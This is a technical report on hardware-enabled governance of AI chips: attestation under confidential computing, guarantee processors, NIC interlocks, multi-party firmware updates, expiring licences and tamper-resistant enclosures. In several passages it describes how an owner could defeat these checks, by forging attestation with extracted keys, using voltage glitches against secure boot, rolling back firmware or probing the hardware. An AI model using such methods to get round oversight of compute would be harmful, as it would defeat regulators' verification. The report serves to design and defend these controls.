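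OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, released in September 2026, protects a developer's model from a customer who runs it on their own servers. Normally the developer has only a contract to control what the customer does with the model. Under the manifest, the weights stay encrypted until the servers prove that they meet the developer's conditions. According to Pogorelec, the workload first requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The CPU (and the GPU, if the developer requires it) then signs a statement that binds the challenge to a measurement of the workload. The broker checks the evidence's signatures, certificates and freshness, and whether the keys have been revoked. If any check fails, the broker withholds the decryption key.

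OPAQUE reports a bench test of this exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demo uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and it runs the broker and the workload as one ordinary program. Its test suite has 91 checks, which cover the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. Passing them shows that the software follows the specification, which is useful to a developer writing a compatible broker but of little use to an inspector.

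### From one server to a whole rack

All of these systems depend on what the chips can attest to, and this has changed quickly. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne reported that Nvidia's implementation of confidential computing worked only within a single server with an AMD or Intel CPU. It didn't support Nvidia's Grace CPU, which excluded the NVL72 racks.

Within one server, an H100 could run alone in protected mode, or eight could share a mode called Protected PCIe. In this mode Nvidia attested all eight GPUs and the four switches between them, but left the NVLink connections unencrypted to improve performance. Somebody with access to the hardware could therefore read a customer's data on those links. An auditor also has to worry that somebody could alter the data, because the log would then describe a computation that the GPUs did not perform.

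Blackwell chips have dedicated circuits for encrypting NVLink, but the software took longer. Nvidia moved single-GPU protection on the B200 to general availability in its August 2025 release notes. A user who could not get NVLink working in a protected eight-GPU machine was told in the developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* to wait for a coming release, and later confirmed that a newer driver had solved the problem.

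In January 2026 Nvidia announced its next-generation rack, Vera Rubin NVL72. VentureBeat reported that the rack encrypts every connection across its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and NVLink network. In a briefing quoted in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, the company called it the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment". Nvidia's current product page describes a single security domain that covers all these processors and the links between them.

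| System | Largest protected group | NVLink encryption | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, single-GPU mode | 1 GPU | Not needed | General release in February 2024 |
| H100 and H200, Protected PCIe | 8 GPUs | No | General release |
| B200 | 8 GPUs | Yes | One GPU from August 2025, eight with a later driver |
| B300 | 8 GPUs | Yes | Nvidia published speed tests in July 2026 |
| Grace Blackwell NVL72 | Not specified | Not specified | Support announced in October 2026 |
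| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Yes | Racks on sale; protected mode unconfirmed |

Nvidia's page for the Vera Rubin NVL72, the rack in the last row, describes it as in full production, with manufacturers shipping systems. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026) carried an announcement on 27 October that Oracle's cloud customers could rent it. But customers who can rent the rack can't necessarily turn on protection across all of it, as the delay with Blackwell showed.

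Six days earlier, Nvidia had announced confidential-computing support for more systems. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, listed Grace Blackwell NVL72 and two eight-GPU Rubin systems among the additions, but not Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia may already have counted that rack as supported, or its software may not have been ready. A buyer who needs the feature should ask for an attestation report that covers all 72 GPUs.

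The same announcement introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets a model developer run protected workloads directly on rented servers, without a layer of virtual machines, and manage all the software. Google planned to offer it on GB300 racks. Running on bare metal brings confidential computing closer to how large developers like to work, but it gives a developer under inspection control of everything above the hardware, so the auditor relies even more on the attestation.

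A frontier training run would still span many racks. The earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP cap used 16,000 H100s, which make 2,000 protected environments in groups of eight. Groups of 72 would reduce that to 223, but software would have to encrypt the traffic between racks and combine 223 logs into one record of the run. Nvidia's documents describe protection up to the edge of the rack, and none of the three systems above has publicly demonstrated a combined log on this scale.

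Nvidia's customers already depend on the basic feature, which supports the claim that a GPU is genuine and its software matches a known measurement. The evidence for that claim is therefore at the commercial grade, TRL 8 or 9, but checking the claim is not yet routine. In a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC, cited by VentureBeat, 18% of organisations were using confidential computing in production and 57% were running pilots. About 84% of respondents reported difficulties with validating attestations.

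### The cost in speed

Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance with confidential computing on. Its July 2026 test compared a B300 server with the protection on and off, running Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters. Protection reduced output by 2.0% to 7.5% with prompts of 1,024 tokens and by 1.0% to 3.6% with prompts of 8,192 tokens, depending on how many requests arrived at once. The simple average loss was about 5% for the shorter prompts and 3% for the longer ones, so 98% is close to the best case.

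The loss has two causes. The CPU has to encrypt every instruction it sends to the GPU, which matters most for small jobs. Encrypted transfers between the CPU and GPU are also slower because the data first go through a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. Newer CPUs and Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the connection directly and skip the buffer.

According to Petrie and Aarne's rough guide, owners would accept a 3% to 5% overhead if a regulation required it, but probably not otherwise. That figure is also for serving a model. Training across many racks sends far more data between GPUs, and Nvidia's post has no training results, so the overhead for a capped training run is still unknown.

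Protected mode also has practical drawbacks. According to Nvidia's operations guide, some features of CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, don't work in protected mode. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, which covers workloads in containers, requires every GPU on a server to be in protected mode and belong to the same virtual machine. An operator therefore can't protect half a server for an audited job and use the other half for something else.

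### What the owner can still do

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can prove what ran inside it, but it can't stop the owner from turning the protection off and running something else. Petrie and Aarne therefore regard TEE software as a tool for verification, not enforcement.

The Weight Custody Manifest shows one partial remedy. A chip owner who can run any program still can't run a model protected this way without its key. This works for a finished model that somebody else controls, but it doesn't restrict a developer training a new model from scratch, who needs no key.

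Petrie and Aarne also suggest that a chipmaker could use firmware to add the licence requirement described earlier, and a regulator could issue licences only to owners whose logs were in order. That would turn verification into a kind of enforcement on existing chips. The scheme is still only a design, and it would need the manufacturer's cooperation and firmware that withstands physical attack.

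The harder problem is physical access. Confidential computing was developed for customers who distrust a cloud provider's software but don't expect the provider to attack its own servers in a laboratory. With a flexHEG, the party being checked may own the building. Nertney and Mandakolathur say Nvidia's design covers basic physical attacks, such as attaching a listening device to a connection, but they put sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. Research in 2025 showed that this exclusion matters in practice. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key was authorised or extracted from the hardware by an attacker, so a false log signed with a stolen key would look exactly like a true one.

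Outsiders also have trouble examining the system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together Nvidia's design from scattered sources. Only the driver's kernel module was open source, and for some of the other components the paper could offer only informed speculation. It also identified security weaknesses, which were reported to Nvidia. Nvidia's reputation may be enough for a business customer, but a Chinese inspector would have to trust an American firm's closed firmware, signing keys and list of known-good values. That falls well short of the flexHEG goal that third parties can verify the system's integrity.

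Protected mode also blocks some of the measurements that a flexHEG would use. Performance counters inside the GPU could help count operations, but Nvidia disables them in full protected mode because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. (A developer mode leaves them on.) According to Petrie and Aarne, the implementation also prevents other companies' devices from reading the GPU's memory, which a plug-in guarantee processor would need to do. An auditor of a 10^26 FLOP cap would therefore have to calculate the count from the logged code. Nvidia could fix this by sending the counts through an encrypted channel to an approved monitor, but it would need an incentive to do so.

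Petrie and Aarne argue that TEE software could still be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break into its own chips. The argument is strongest when the developer rents its servers, because two companies would then have to collude, and the one with physical access would risk its whole cloud business for a customer's benefit. It is weaker when the developer owns its data centres, though employees could still report the scheme and courts could punish it.

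For use between states, they see TEE software as a stopgap while engineers build hardware that both sides can trust. Inspectors could add tamper-evident seals, and separate sensors, such as power meters, could show whether a data centre was running heavier workloads than its logs recorded. Location checks could help confirm that the chips were where their owner had declared. Intelligence agencies would be looking for attempts to get around the controls anyway. To cheat, an owner would have to defeat several of these safeguards at once, on enough chips to matter, without anyone noticing.

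Petrie and Aarne expect that programs written to check workloads inside TEEs as a stopgap would later transfer to a dedicated guarantee processor, as long as that processor has access to the same information about the workload.

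## Building a guarantee processor that accepts new rules

The location of a dedicated guarantee processor determines how much of the workload it can monitor. Inside the accelerator, it could read almost everything, but only the chipmaker can put it there. Almost anyone could add one in a spare slot at the edge of the server, but the owner could then feed it false readings much more easily.

### Six possible positions

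Petrie and Aarne discuss several components that could serve as the guarantee processor. The table compares six of them, assuming an attacker who can open the server.

| Position | Data it could read | Difficulty of feeding it false data | Help from manufacturers | Retrofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing cores on the accelerator die | The whole chip, including its memory controllers | High | The chipmaker has to sign the firmware | Yes, as a firmware update |
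| Processor inside HBM | Weights and intermediate results | High | Memory and accelerator makers have to redesign their products | No |
| Separate chiplet beside the accelerator | Whatever the chipmaker connects to it | High | The chipmaker has to redesign the package | No |
| NIC | Traffic between servers, and HBM on request | High for encrypted traffic, lower for HBM | Helpful, but another company can supply the card | Yes |
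| Plug-in server-management module (DC-SCM) | Power use and board status, possibly HBM | Fairly low | Little | Yes |
| Spare PCIe slot | HBM on request | Fairly low | Little, unless the chipmaker blocks access | Yes |

Nvidia's GPUs reportedly each contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores based on the open RISC-V standard. Some of these cores run the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver and has access to everything in the GPU. A firmware update could add guarantee logic there without new hardware, and an attacker would struggle to alter signals that never leave the chip. But the design is proprietary, so a foreign inspector would again have to trust Nvidia.

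Memory makers could also build a guarantee processor into HBM, where it could take snapshots of a workload and recheck parts of it. Today's HBM has little or no programmable logic, but Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add some to make certain calculations more efficient. All leading accelerators use HBM, so one design might serve many of them.

A chiplet, a separate piece of silicon in the same package, could have a fully public design while the accelerator's design stayed secret. Petrie and colleagues preferred a separate chip in 2024 partly for this reason. They also warned that somebody could divert accelerators from the supply chain before the second chip was attached. The chipmaker could prevent this by pairing the two chips cryptographically, so that the accelerator would not run without the second chip.

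The DC-SCM is a standard plug-in card for managing a server. Data-centre operators can already replace it without changing the motherboard, and the NVL72 uses a slightly smaller version with the same electrical connections. The card can access power readings, but it isn't on the main data path.

A device in a PCIe slot has a similar problem. Each NVL72 tray has eight slots for storage drives, and some may be empty. A device in an empty slot could use direct memory access (DMA) to read the accelerator's memory without going through the CPU. But these reads pass through several other components, and a sophisticated attacker might alter one of them to return false data.

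### An interlock on the network card

Petrie and Aarne consider the NIC the most promising component for outside developers to modify. It already carries the traffic between servers, so it can serve as the interlock in the earlier FLOP-counting example. Modern NICs also have programmable processors and dedicated encryption circuits. Nvidia's ConnectX-8, for instance, handles up to 800 gigabits a second. A NIC is usually simpler than a CPU, with fewer places for attackers to look for flaws.

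It also means engineers only need to understand the data going in and out of the accelerator, not how the chip works inside. They could therefore adapt one design to Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs or a new Chinese accelerator.

The main drawback is that NVLink traffic and the host CPUs' instructions don't have to pass through a NIC. The interlock would therefore have to treat everything behind it as one unit, probably a whole rack.

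That could still work for the 10^26 FLOP cap. Each rack would have one entry in the log, and the guarantee processors would assume that all of the rack's operations contributed to any data it sent out. This would overcount if the rack was running two unrelated jobs, but it would never undercount as long as the rack's own figure was accurate. The secure enclosure would have to cover the NVLink switches too, so that nobody could join two racks with a hidden cable. The separate front-end network would need its own interlock.

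A NIC also can't switch an accelerator off, but it can disconnect the accelerator from the others, which is nearly as good for enforcing a cap on training. At the earlier rate of 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, 72 isolated accelerators would need about 110 years to perform 10^26 operations. Chips five times as fast would still need 22 years. Disconnecting accelerators would do little to enforce a rule that a single rack can break, such as a ban on running a particular model.

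Before a job starts, the guarantee processors have to establish which accelerators may exchange data. Petrie and Aarne propose roughly this procedure:

1. The operator declares the network, listing the devices and which ones may send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices it will send to, either in a local table or by asking an outside authority for approval.
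3. It creates a random session key for its outgoing data and sends this key to each approved recipient, encrypted with the recipient's public key.
4. The recipients decrypt the session key and load it into their encryption hardware.

Any device that isn't on the list receives only data it can't read. This can limit the size of a cluster without counting operations. If the processors have to contact an outside authority, other governments can also find out how large a cluster is before it starts work.

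Each sender uses the same session key for all its recipients because training often involves sending identical data to many accelerators. This saves effort, but an attacker who breaks into one device can read or forge data from every device that sends to it. Senders could limit forgery by regularly signing a hash of their past messages with their private keys. Switches that do arithmetic on data in transit, such as adding up results from several GPUs, would also need guarantee processors because they have to decrypt the data first.

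Getting the card into data centres may be harder than designing it. Large cloud companies have their own network protocols and encryption hardware, which would be possible but costly to replace. Petrie and Aarne suggest working on a less disruptive component, such as the DC-SCM, if those companies aren't willing to help, though the result would be somewhat less secure and less capable.

### What the processor has to be able to do

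The specification combines a security chip, a fast network device and a modest AI processor.

| Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|
| About 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power | Recalculate samples of the accelerator's work |
| AES-GCM encryption at 800 Gb/s, with a path to 1,600 Gb/s | Protect network traffic without slowing it down |
| A buffer on the data path, and DMA | Read samples of the traffic and the accelerator's memory |
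| Secure boot and rollback protection | Run only authorised firmware, and never an outdated version |
| A trusted clock | Apply expiry dates and waiting periods |
| A secure random number generator | Create keys and choose unpredictable samples |
| Hardware for public-key cryptography, ideally quantum-resistant | Check updates and sign certificates |
| Protection against voltage glitches | Stop attackers from disrupting a security check |
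| Storage for months of logs | Keep evidence for later audits |

The figure of 1/192 comes from the Blackwell chip, which has 192 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its arithmetic. A guarantee processor as powerful as one of them could recheck about one operation in 192. If the processor chooses which operations to check at random and the accelerator falsifies 1,000 operations, the chance of missing all 1,000 is (191/192)^1000, or about 0.5%. This assumes that the processor has the true inputs and that the attacker can't predict which operations it will check.

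Even this modest share is demanding for a chip that outsiders are supposed to audit. One 192nd of an H100's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic is about 10 trillion operations a second, and a Blackwell chip is faster. Petrie and Aarne accept that a slower processor could work, and the arithmetic is consistent with that. A processor a tenth as fast would miss 1,000 false operations 59% of the time, but it would miss 10,000 only 0.5% of the time. They guess that an accelerator might start ten large operations a second, so 10,000 would take about 17 minutes. A slower processor would therefore be enough to catch someone who cheats throughout a long training run, but it would be less effective against someone who needs to falsify only a few operations.

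Storage should be easier. By a rough estimate, each accelerator would produce 10 kilobytes of log data a second, or about 78 gigabytes over three months, which fits on ordinary flash memory. But the owner could rewrite this memory, so the processor would also need a little secure memory to hold a fingerprint of the log.

Voltage glitches are a common way to defeat secure boot. The attacker loads modified firmware, then disturbs the power supply at the exact moment the chip checks the signature, which can make an unprotected chip accept the firmware. Designers can make this harder by repeating important steps and comparing the results, or by having two cores run the same instructions in parallel.

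The people relying on the processor also need evidence that its manufacturer hasn't added a backdoor. If the design is public, inspectors can scan randomly selected finished chips and compare the scans with the published design. Another option is to run the guarantee logic on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. An FPGA's regular structure may make it easier to inspect. Engineers can also arrange the same logic in different ways, so a saboteur at the factory can't be sure where to put a malicious circuit.

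Rival governments could also each supply a processor. If there were two, either could stop the accelerator by disagreeing with the other, while three could decide by majority. Petrie and Aarne caution that adding manufacturers may increase the risk that one compromised processor sabotages the system.

### How much work encryption would take

AES-GCM, the proposed method, encrypts data and adds a tag used to detect alteration. It uses AES to encrypt a running counter, producing a stream of random-looking bytes that it combines with the data. The stream doesn't depend on the data, so the hardware can prepare it in advance and add almost no delay. The counter's starting value must never repeat under the same key, because a single repeat could help an attacker work out secret key material.

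To estimate the cost, Petrie and Aarne count about 14 rounds of four operations for each byte, which they round to 50. The tag adds about half as much again, for a total of 75 operations per byte. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so the share of its computing power needed is:

bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic to encrypt | Data rate | Share of an H100's computing power |
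|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3,000 GB/s | About 11% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | About 3% |
| PCIe, leading to the wider network | 128 GB/s | About 0.5% |
| One 800 Gb/s NIC | 100 GB/s | About 0.4% |

The first three results are theirs, and the NIC figure follows from the same formula. Their printed calculation for PCIe mistakenly reuses the HBM data rate, which would give 11%. The correct rate gives the 0.5% they report.

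These percentages are a rough guide to how much dedicated circuitry the encryption would need, not to how much a GPU would slow down if it did the encryption in software. The H100's peak figure is for circuits that multiply matrices, and AES mostly needs table look-ups and bit operations that those circuits can't do. Encrypting NVLink traffic in software could therefore slow the GPU by far more than 3%.

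The NIC avoids most of this difficulty because current cards already have encryption circuits that run at network speed. An interlock without enough encryption capacity could use random checks instead. The sender and receiver would share a secret seed that determines which blocks of data carry a genuine tag. The rest would carry fake tags that look the same, and the receiver would check only some of the genuine ones. These checks would probably miss a change to a single block but detect changes to thousands. This method doesn't hide the data, and it makes the system's security harder to analyse.

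### Three signatures out of five

A phone or laptop normally accepts new firmware if the manufacturer has signed it. A flexHEG could use the same method, but require signatures from at least k of n authorised parties.

Suppose five governments, A to E, each hold a signing key, and an update needs signatures from three of them. The guarantee processor hashes the new firmware, ignores duplicate signatures and any from parties not on its list, and checks the rest against its stored public keys. If an update arrives with signatures from A, B, B again and an outsider F, only two count, and the processor keeps the old rules. If D also signs, the processor can install the update.

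Any three of the five governments could approve a change. A thief with two stolen keys couldn't, and the system would still work if two governments lost their keys. But three governments could impose a rule on the other two, and if they could also change the list of authorised parties, they could remove them from it in a single update.

Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest different thresholds for different changes. Three signatures might be enough to adjust a number within an agreed range, such as lowering a training cap from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Replacing the whole program or changing the list might take four. The signatures should also be quantum-resistant, because an attacker who could forge them would control every device.

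Besides counting signatures, the processor has to reject old firmware, because last year's version still has valid signatures. The owner could reinstall it to return to looser rules or to exploit a flaw that the parties have since fixed. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a version number that can only increase. The processor won't start any firmware with a lower number.

A government can prove that it signed an update by showing the signature, but proving that it did not sign one is much harder and would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its key. Three allied governments could therefore secretly sign a lenient version for their own data centres. Other parties could refuse certificates from that version, but they couldn't stop the three from running it.

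### Licences that expire

The renewable licences described earlier would keep owners from simply ignoring a new rule. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each licence has an expiry date and a minimum firmware version.

For example, an owner installs a three-month licence on 1 January while running version 7. On 2 January the governments approve version 8, which contains a stricter rule. The current licence allows the owner to keep using version 7 until the end of March. The next licence requires version 8, so the owner must then install it or stop using the chip. A three-month licence lets an owner ignore a new rule for up to three months, or longer if the owner can collect licences in advance.

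Shorter licences reduce the delay but make more work for operators. Data centres that aren't connected to the internet could receive licences every day through a data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction, without giving anyone a way to extract data. Petrie and colleagues also suggest making the interval adjustable, so the authorised parties could shorten it in a crisis.

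The processor needs a clock that the owner can't stop or turn back. It could count the chip's working cycles instead, but the owner could then save up permitted use by leaving chips idle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes licences for a set amount of work, measured in operations or memory transfers. When a licence runs out, the chip could shut down or continue at reduced capacity.

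Licences also give the signatories a new power to shut down chips or exempt them from a new rule, and no single signing threshold solves both problems. If three of the five governments have to sign each licence, any three can stop every accelerator under the agreement by not signing. With a threshold of four, any two could do it. A threshold of two would make a shutdown less likely, but any two governments could then keep issuing licences that allow an old version, and chips using those licences would never have to adopt the new rule.

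The irrevocable fallback would make a shutdown less severe by letting chips keep running under a minimal set of rules. But owners would have little reason to accept stricter rules if the fallback allowed too much, and little protection if it allowed too little.

### A version that needs only firmware

Licensing doesn't necessarily require a new processor. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple licensing design that could run on accelerators already in use. The design is meant to make smuggled or stolen chips useless, so it only switches a chip on or off and doesn't examine the workload.

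Each licence contains the ID of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence with the right ID, a number higher than any it has used before, a sensible allowance and a valid signature from the regulator. If it finds one, it records the number and adds the allowance to its meter. The meter counts down as the chip works, and when it reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

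The example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in about a week.

Each part of this procedure blocks a particular way of cheating. The chip ID prevents an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the rising licence number prevents reuse. Secure boot keeps out firmware that lacks the licence check. The regulator could discourage stockpiling by issuing new licences only after receiving a signed report that the chip has used its previous ones. If several regulators have to sign each licence, stealing one regulator's key is not enough to forge one. Redundant meters can expose tampering with the cycle count, but a mismatch has to carry a penalty, such as cancelling the rest of the licence.

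The difficult part is recording which licences the chip has used, because an owner could restore an earlier copy of ordinary flash memory and reuse a licence. Petrie suggests keeping the record in eFuses, tiny links that the chip can change but never reset. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of them to spare. If each licence used one eFuse, weekly licences would use up 100 in less than two years. Three-month licences would need only 20 in five years, but would slow down any response to an emergency.

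A chip without enough secure memory could instead send the regulator a random number each time it starts and wait for a signed reply that works only once. But the owner would have to contact the regulator after every restart.

Nvidia's product brief for the H100 describes secure boot, rollback protection and a way to revoke keys. Petrie infers that the chip has the main features needed, although the brief doesn't list how much secure memory is free. He estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. No proof of concept appears to be public, so the design is still at the paper stage.

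Nvidia would have to sign the firmware, and owners of existing chips would have to install it. Regulators could make installation a condition for buying more chips or keeping a warranty, but an owner of smuggled chips may not expect to get either anyway. Installation also has to raise the stored version number, or the owner could go back to older firmware without the check. One faulty release would create the same problem on every chip that stayed on that version.

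Physical attacks would remain possible, though Petrie argues that they may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Those obstacles are a reasonable defence against a smuggler, but a state with specialists and a strong motive might overcome them.

### What engineers have built

Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that measures power use at high resolution, but they don't name its builder or report any results. A web search turns up neither, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list doesn't identify the device. The prototype might be the one that Petrie and colleagues were building in August 2024. Most of that device's cost was the AI processor, and no results from it are easy to find either.

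Power readings are attractive because an owner can't easily falsify them without altering the hardware. Two small public projects use similar methods. The Manifund proposal *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a plan to use physical sensors to distinguish between training, inference and other work. The researcher had already built a classifier that used Nvidia's software readings of how busy each part of the GPU was. An owner could falsify those readings by exploiting flaws in Nvidia's software or controlling the operating system, so the researcher planned to collect separate readings from the physical sensors. The proposal contains no test results.

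*Estimating LLM training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* estimates the number of operations in a training run. The research institute Epoch AI makes such estimates by multiplying the number of accelerators by the time they ran and their expected utilisation. The Jetson project extends this method with measurements of power and actual utilisation. It is a useful bench test, but the Jetson is a small single-board computer, and the project doesn't show that the method works on thousands of linked GPUs or against an owner who deliberately wastes power.

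The security core of a guarantee processor could build on existing open designs. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root of trust, the component that checks a device's software before it runs. Caliptra is an open design for the same purpose inside data-centre chips. zeroRISC has worked on quantum-resistant secure boot for OpenTitan, which would meet another requirement. Petrie and Aarne suggest OpenTitan as a possible starting point. Engineers would still have to add a fast network connection, access to the accelerator's memory and enough computing power to recheck the accelerator's work.

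Intel's Management Engine, a separate processor inside many of its CPUs, is also a commercial precedent for licensing by hardware. It has supported anti-theft features and licences for particular capabilities. A chipmaker can therefore put such a controller in a mass-market product, though the Management Engine's closed design would be unsuitable for a treaty.

Amazon's Nitro cards are the closest commercial equivalent to a NIC interlock. Amazon moves sensitive tasks from the server's main processor to the card, which keeps customers' virtual machines separate. Amazon also fits its own network cards to its NVL72 systems, so a large operator can replace the network card on current Nvidia hardware. But Amazon designs, installs and controls these cards itself, so the arrangement does not provide an independent check on the hardware's owner.

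FPGA cards would give outside engineers more freedom. Open designs for 100 Gb/s network cards have existed since 2020, but they run at an eighth of the target speed. In 2025, researchers prototyped a trusted execution environment on an FPGA network card, with secure boot and an AES-GCM engine that works alongside the card's other functions. It protects the user's program on the card but does not yet monitor an accelerator. Commercial programmable cards are faster, but moving extra tasks onto them often reduces their performance, and much of their packet handling is fixed in closed hardware.

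No public demonstration appears to show any of these functions on an H100 or a newer data-centre accelerator:

- an independent interlock that monitors all traffic to and from the accelerator and stops a training job when it breaks a rule
- a guarantee processor that recalculates samples of the accelerator's work during a normal training run
- new rules that take effect only after several parties who distrust one another have signed them
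- a licence that expires and keeps the accelerator from working until the owner installs another

Multi-party updates are probably the easiest to demonstrate. The signature check takes only a few dozen lines of code, and a team could run it on a programmable NIC connected to one GPU. Recalculating the accelerator's work is much harder because the guarantee processor has to read the inputs and the result before the accelerator overwrites them. Petrie and Aarne say engineers first need to measure exactly when memory changes during typical workloads.

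## Enclosing the hardware and responding to tampering

A guarantee processor's signature is worth little if the owner can open the hardware and change how it works. The tools for this are becoming cheaper. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* mentions scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them after manufacture. In a forum comment, jonathan h argued that ion beams can already make edits fine enough for an H100.

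The builder of an enclosure has to decide how much hardware to put inside, whether the enclosure should record a breach or react to it, how it should detect a breach, and what the reaction should do. Heat limits all of these choices.

### How much to put inside

The boundary can surround anything from one chip to a group of racks. The heat figures below cover only the GPUs, at 1,200 watts each.

| Boundary | Heat that has to get out | Main advantage | Main drawback |
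|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | 1.2 kW | Protection can start at the factory | The chipmaker has to build it in |
| Board with one accelerator | 1.2 kW | A breach exposes only one accelerator | Each type of board needs its own design |
| NVL72 tray | 4.8 kW | Trays have standard dimensions | A breach exposes four accelerators |
| NVL72 rack | 86 kW | NVLink traffic stays inside | A breach exposes 72 accelerators |
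| Eight racks | 690 kW | Simple metal walls may be enough | Security depends on guards and inspectors |

Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and install because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. But larger enclosures also give an attacker more surface to search for flaws, and they contain more parts that may need repair. Smaller enclosures require more encryption because more of the data has to leave the protected area. A builder can also put chip-level barriers inside a rack enclosure. The rack enclosure makes it harder to get delicate tools near the chips, and the barriers still protect the chips if someone gets into the rack.

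At the largest scale, *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) sketches a metal enclosure around eight Blackwell racks. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The enclosure would stop the owner from sending data past the inspectors' monitors by radio, sound or hidden cable. The parts, including filters, sensors and jammers, would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The estimate comes from a three-week research project and excludes guards and inspections, which could well cost more than the parts. The enclosure has doors for maintenance, so it doesn't protect a chip from a technician who is allowed inside.

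Security engineers already recommend strong physical protection for AI data centres. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded rack enclosures and accelerators that protect a model even under physical attack. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) covers the security of the whole facility and concludes that one can be built today with proven technology. In both cases the operator wants the protection to work, but a flexHEG enclosure has to work against the operator. Walls and locks designed to protect the operator are therefore useful for flexHEGs only if somebody other than the operator also watches them.

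### Getting 1,200 watts out

In a chip-level design, the barrier can go between the chip and its cold plate, the metal block that carries heat away. It then has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. The temperature difference across a flat layer is roughly

ΔT = P × d ÷ (k × A)

where P is the heat in watts, d the thickness of the layer, k its thermal conductivity and A its area.

A sensing mesh on ordinary plastic film can't go under the cold plate because it would block too much heat, but a thin silicon sensor might work there. As a rough example, suppose 1,200 watts pass through 16 square centimetres of material a tenth of a millimetre thick. A plastic film with a conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree would add 375°C, which no chip would survive. Silicon, with a conductivity of about 120, would add 0.6°C, plus a further amount where the layers meet.

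Alternatively, the barrier can surround both the chip and the cold plate. This allows it to be thicker and made of almost any material, but the coolant has to pass through it. Air-cooled hardware needs openings large enough for a strong airflow, and an attacker could insert a probe through them. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path, and using radio to detect changes in the foam's shape.

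Liquid cooling needs smaller openings. The pipes could pass through the wall behind a similar protective layer, or the coolant inside could circulate in a closed loop. A heat exchanger at the wall would transfer the heat to a second loop outside, so no pipe would lead from the outside to the chip. The closed loop would add a temperature step, leave less space for computing and, if it has its own pump, introduce a moving part that nobody could repair without breaking the seal.

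Coolant pipes can also carry signals, because sound and electricity travel through water. MIRI's sketch has the coolant fall through open air inside a transparent tank, which interrupts the sound and would reveal a hidden cable. A builder who only wants to keep tools away from the chip can leave out the tank.

### Recording a breach or reacting to it

A tamper-evident enclosure is simpler to build than a tamper-responsive one, since it probably needs neither a battery nor a way to destroy anything. Much of the technology already exists. Nuclear inspectors use seals and round-the-clock cameras, and data centres usually have cameras.

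MIRI describes a seal in which the maker embeds a component in clear resin full of reflective particles. Inspectors record the particles' positions and compare them at the next visit. Someone who cut through the resin would have to put every particle back in the same place to avoid detection. This method detects changes made after the seal was applied, but not earlier ones made in the factory.

Petrie and Aarne note that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seal designs, although doing so undetected on a large share of a data centre's accelerators would be much harder.

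A tamper-responsive enclosure has to keep working when no inspector is present and when the power is off. Otherwise an attacker could unplug the accelerator and open it without triggering a response. Batteries can power the sensors during outages and shipping, but they wear out. A flat battery could look the same as an attack, so the builder has to decide whether the device should respond to both in the same way.

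### Three ways to sense a breach

The most established method of detecting tampering is a conductive mesh. A thin track winds back and forth through the enclosure's wall, and a circuit measures its resistance or capacitance. A drill or probe that breaks or displaces the track changes the reading. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and unusual temperatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting several sensors trigger the response independently, so that disabling one isn't enough to prevent it.

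Radio sensing monitors the space inside the enclosure as well as the wall. A transmitter sends out a signal, and receivers measure its reflections, which change when a new object, such as a probe, enters the box. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022) developed this approach and cites leaked documents suggesting that the US National Security Agency could intercept equipment in transit and add backdoors. Accelerators face a similar risk between the factory and the data centre.

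The main gap in the evidence is that researchers tested only metal probes, and a plastic or glass tool might reflect much less. Fans and moving coolant could also change the signal, and it may be difficult to ignore these changes without missing an attacker.

A third method uses a physical unclonable function (PUF), which derives a secret key from small manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce. In an enclosure, it would work roughly like this:

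1. The device measures the electrical properties of a mesh in its own wall, which differ slightly from one unit to the next.
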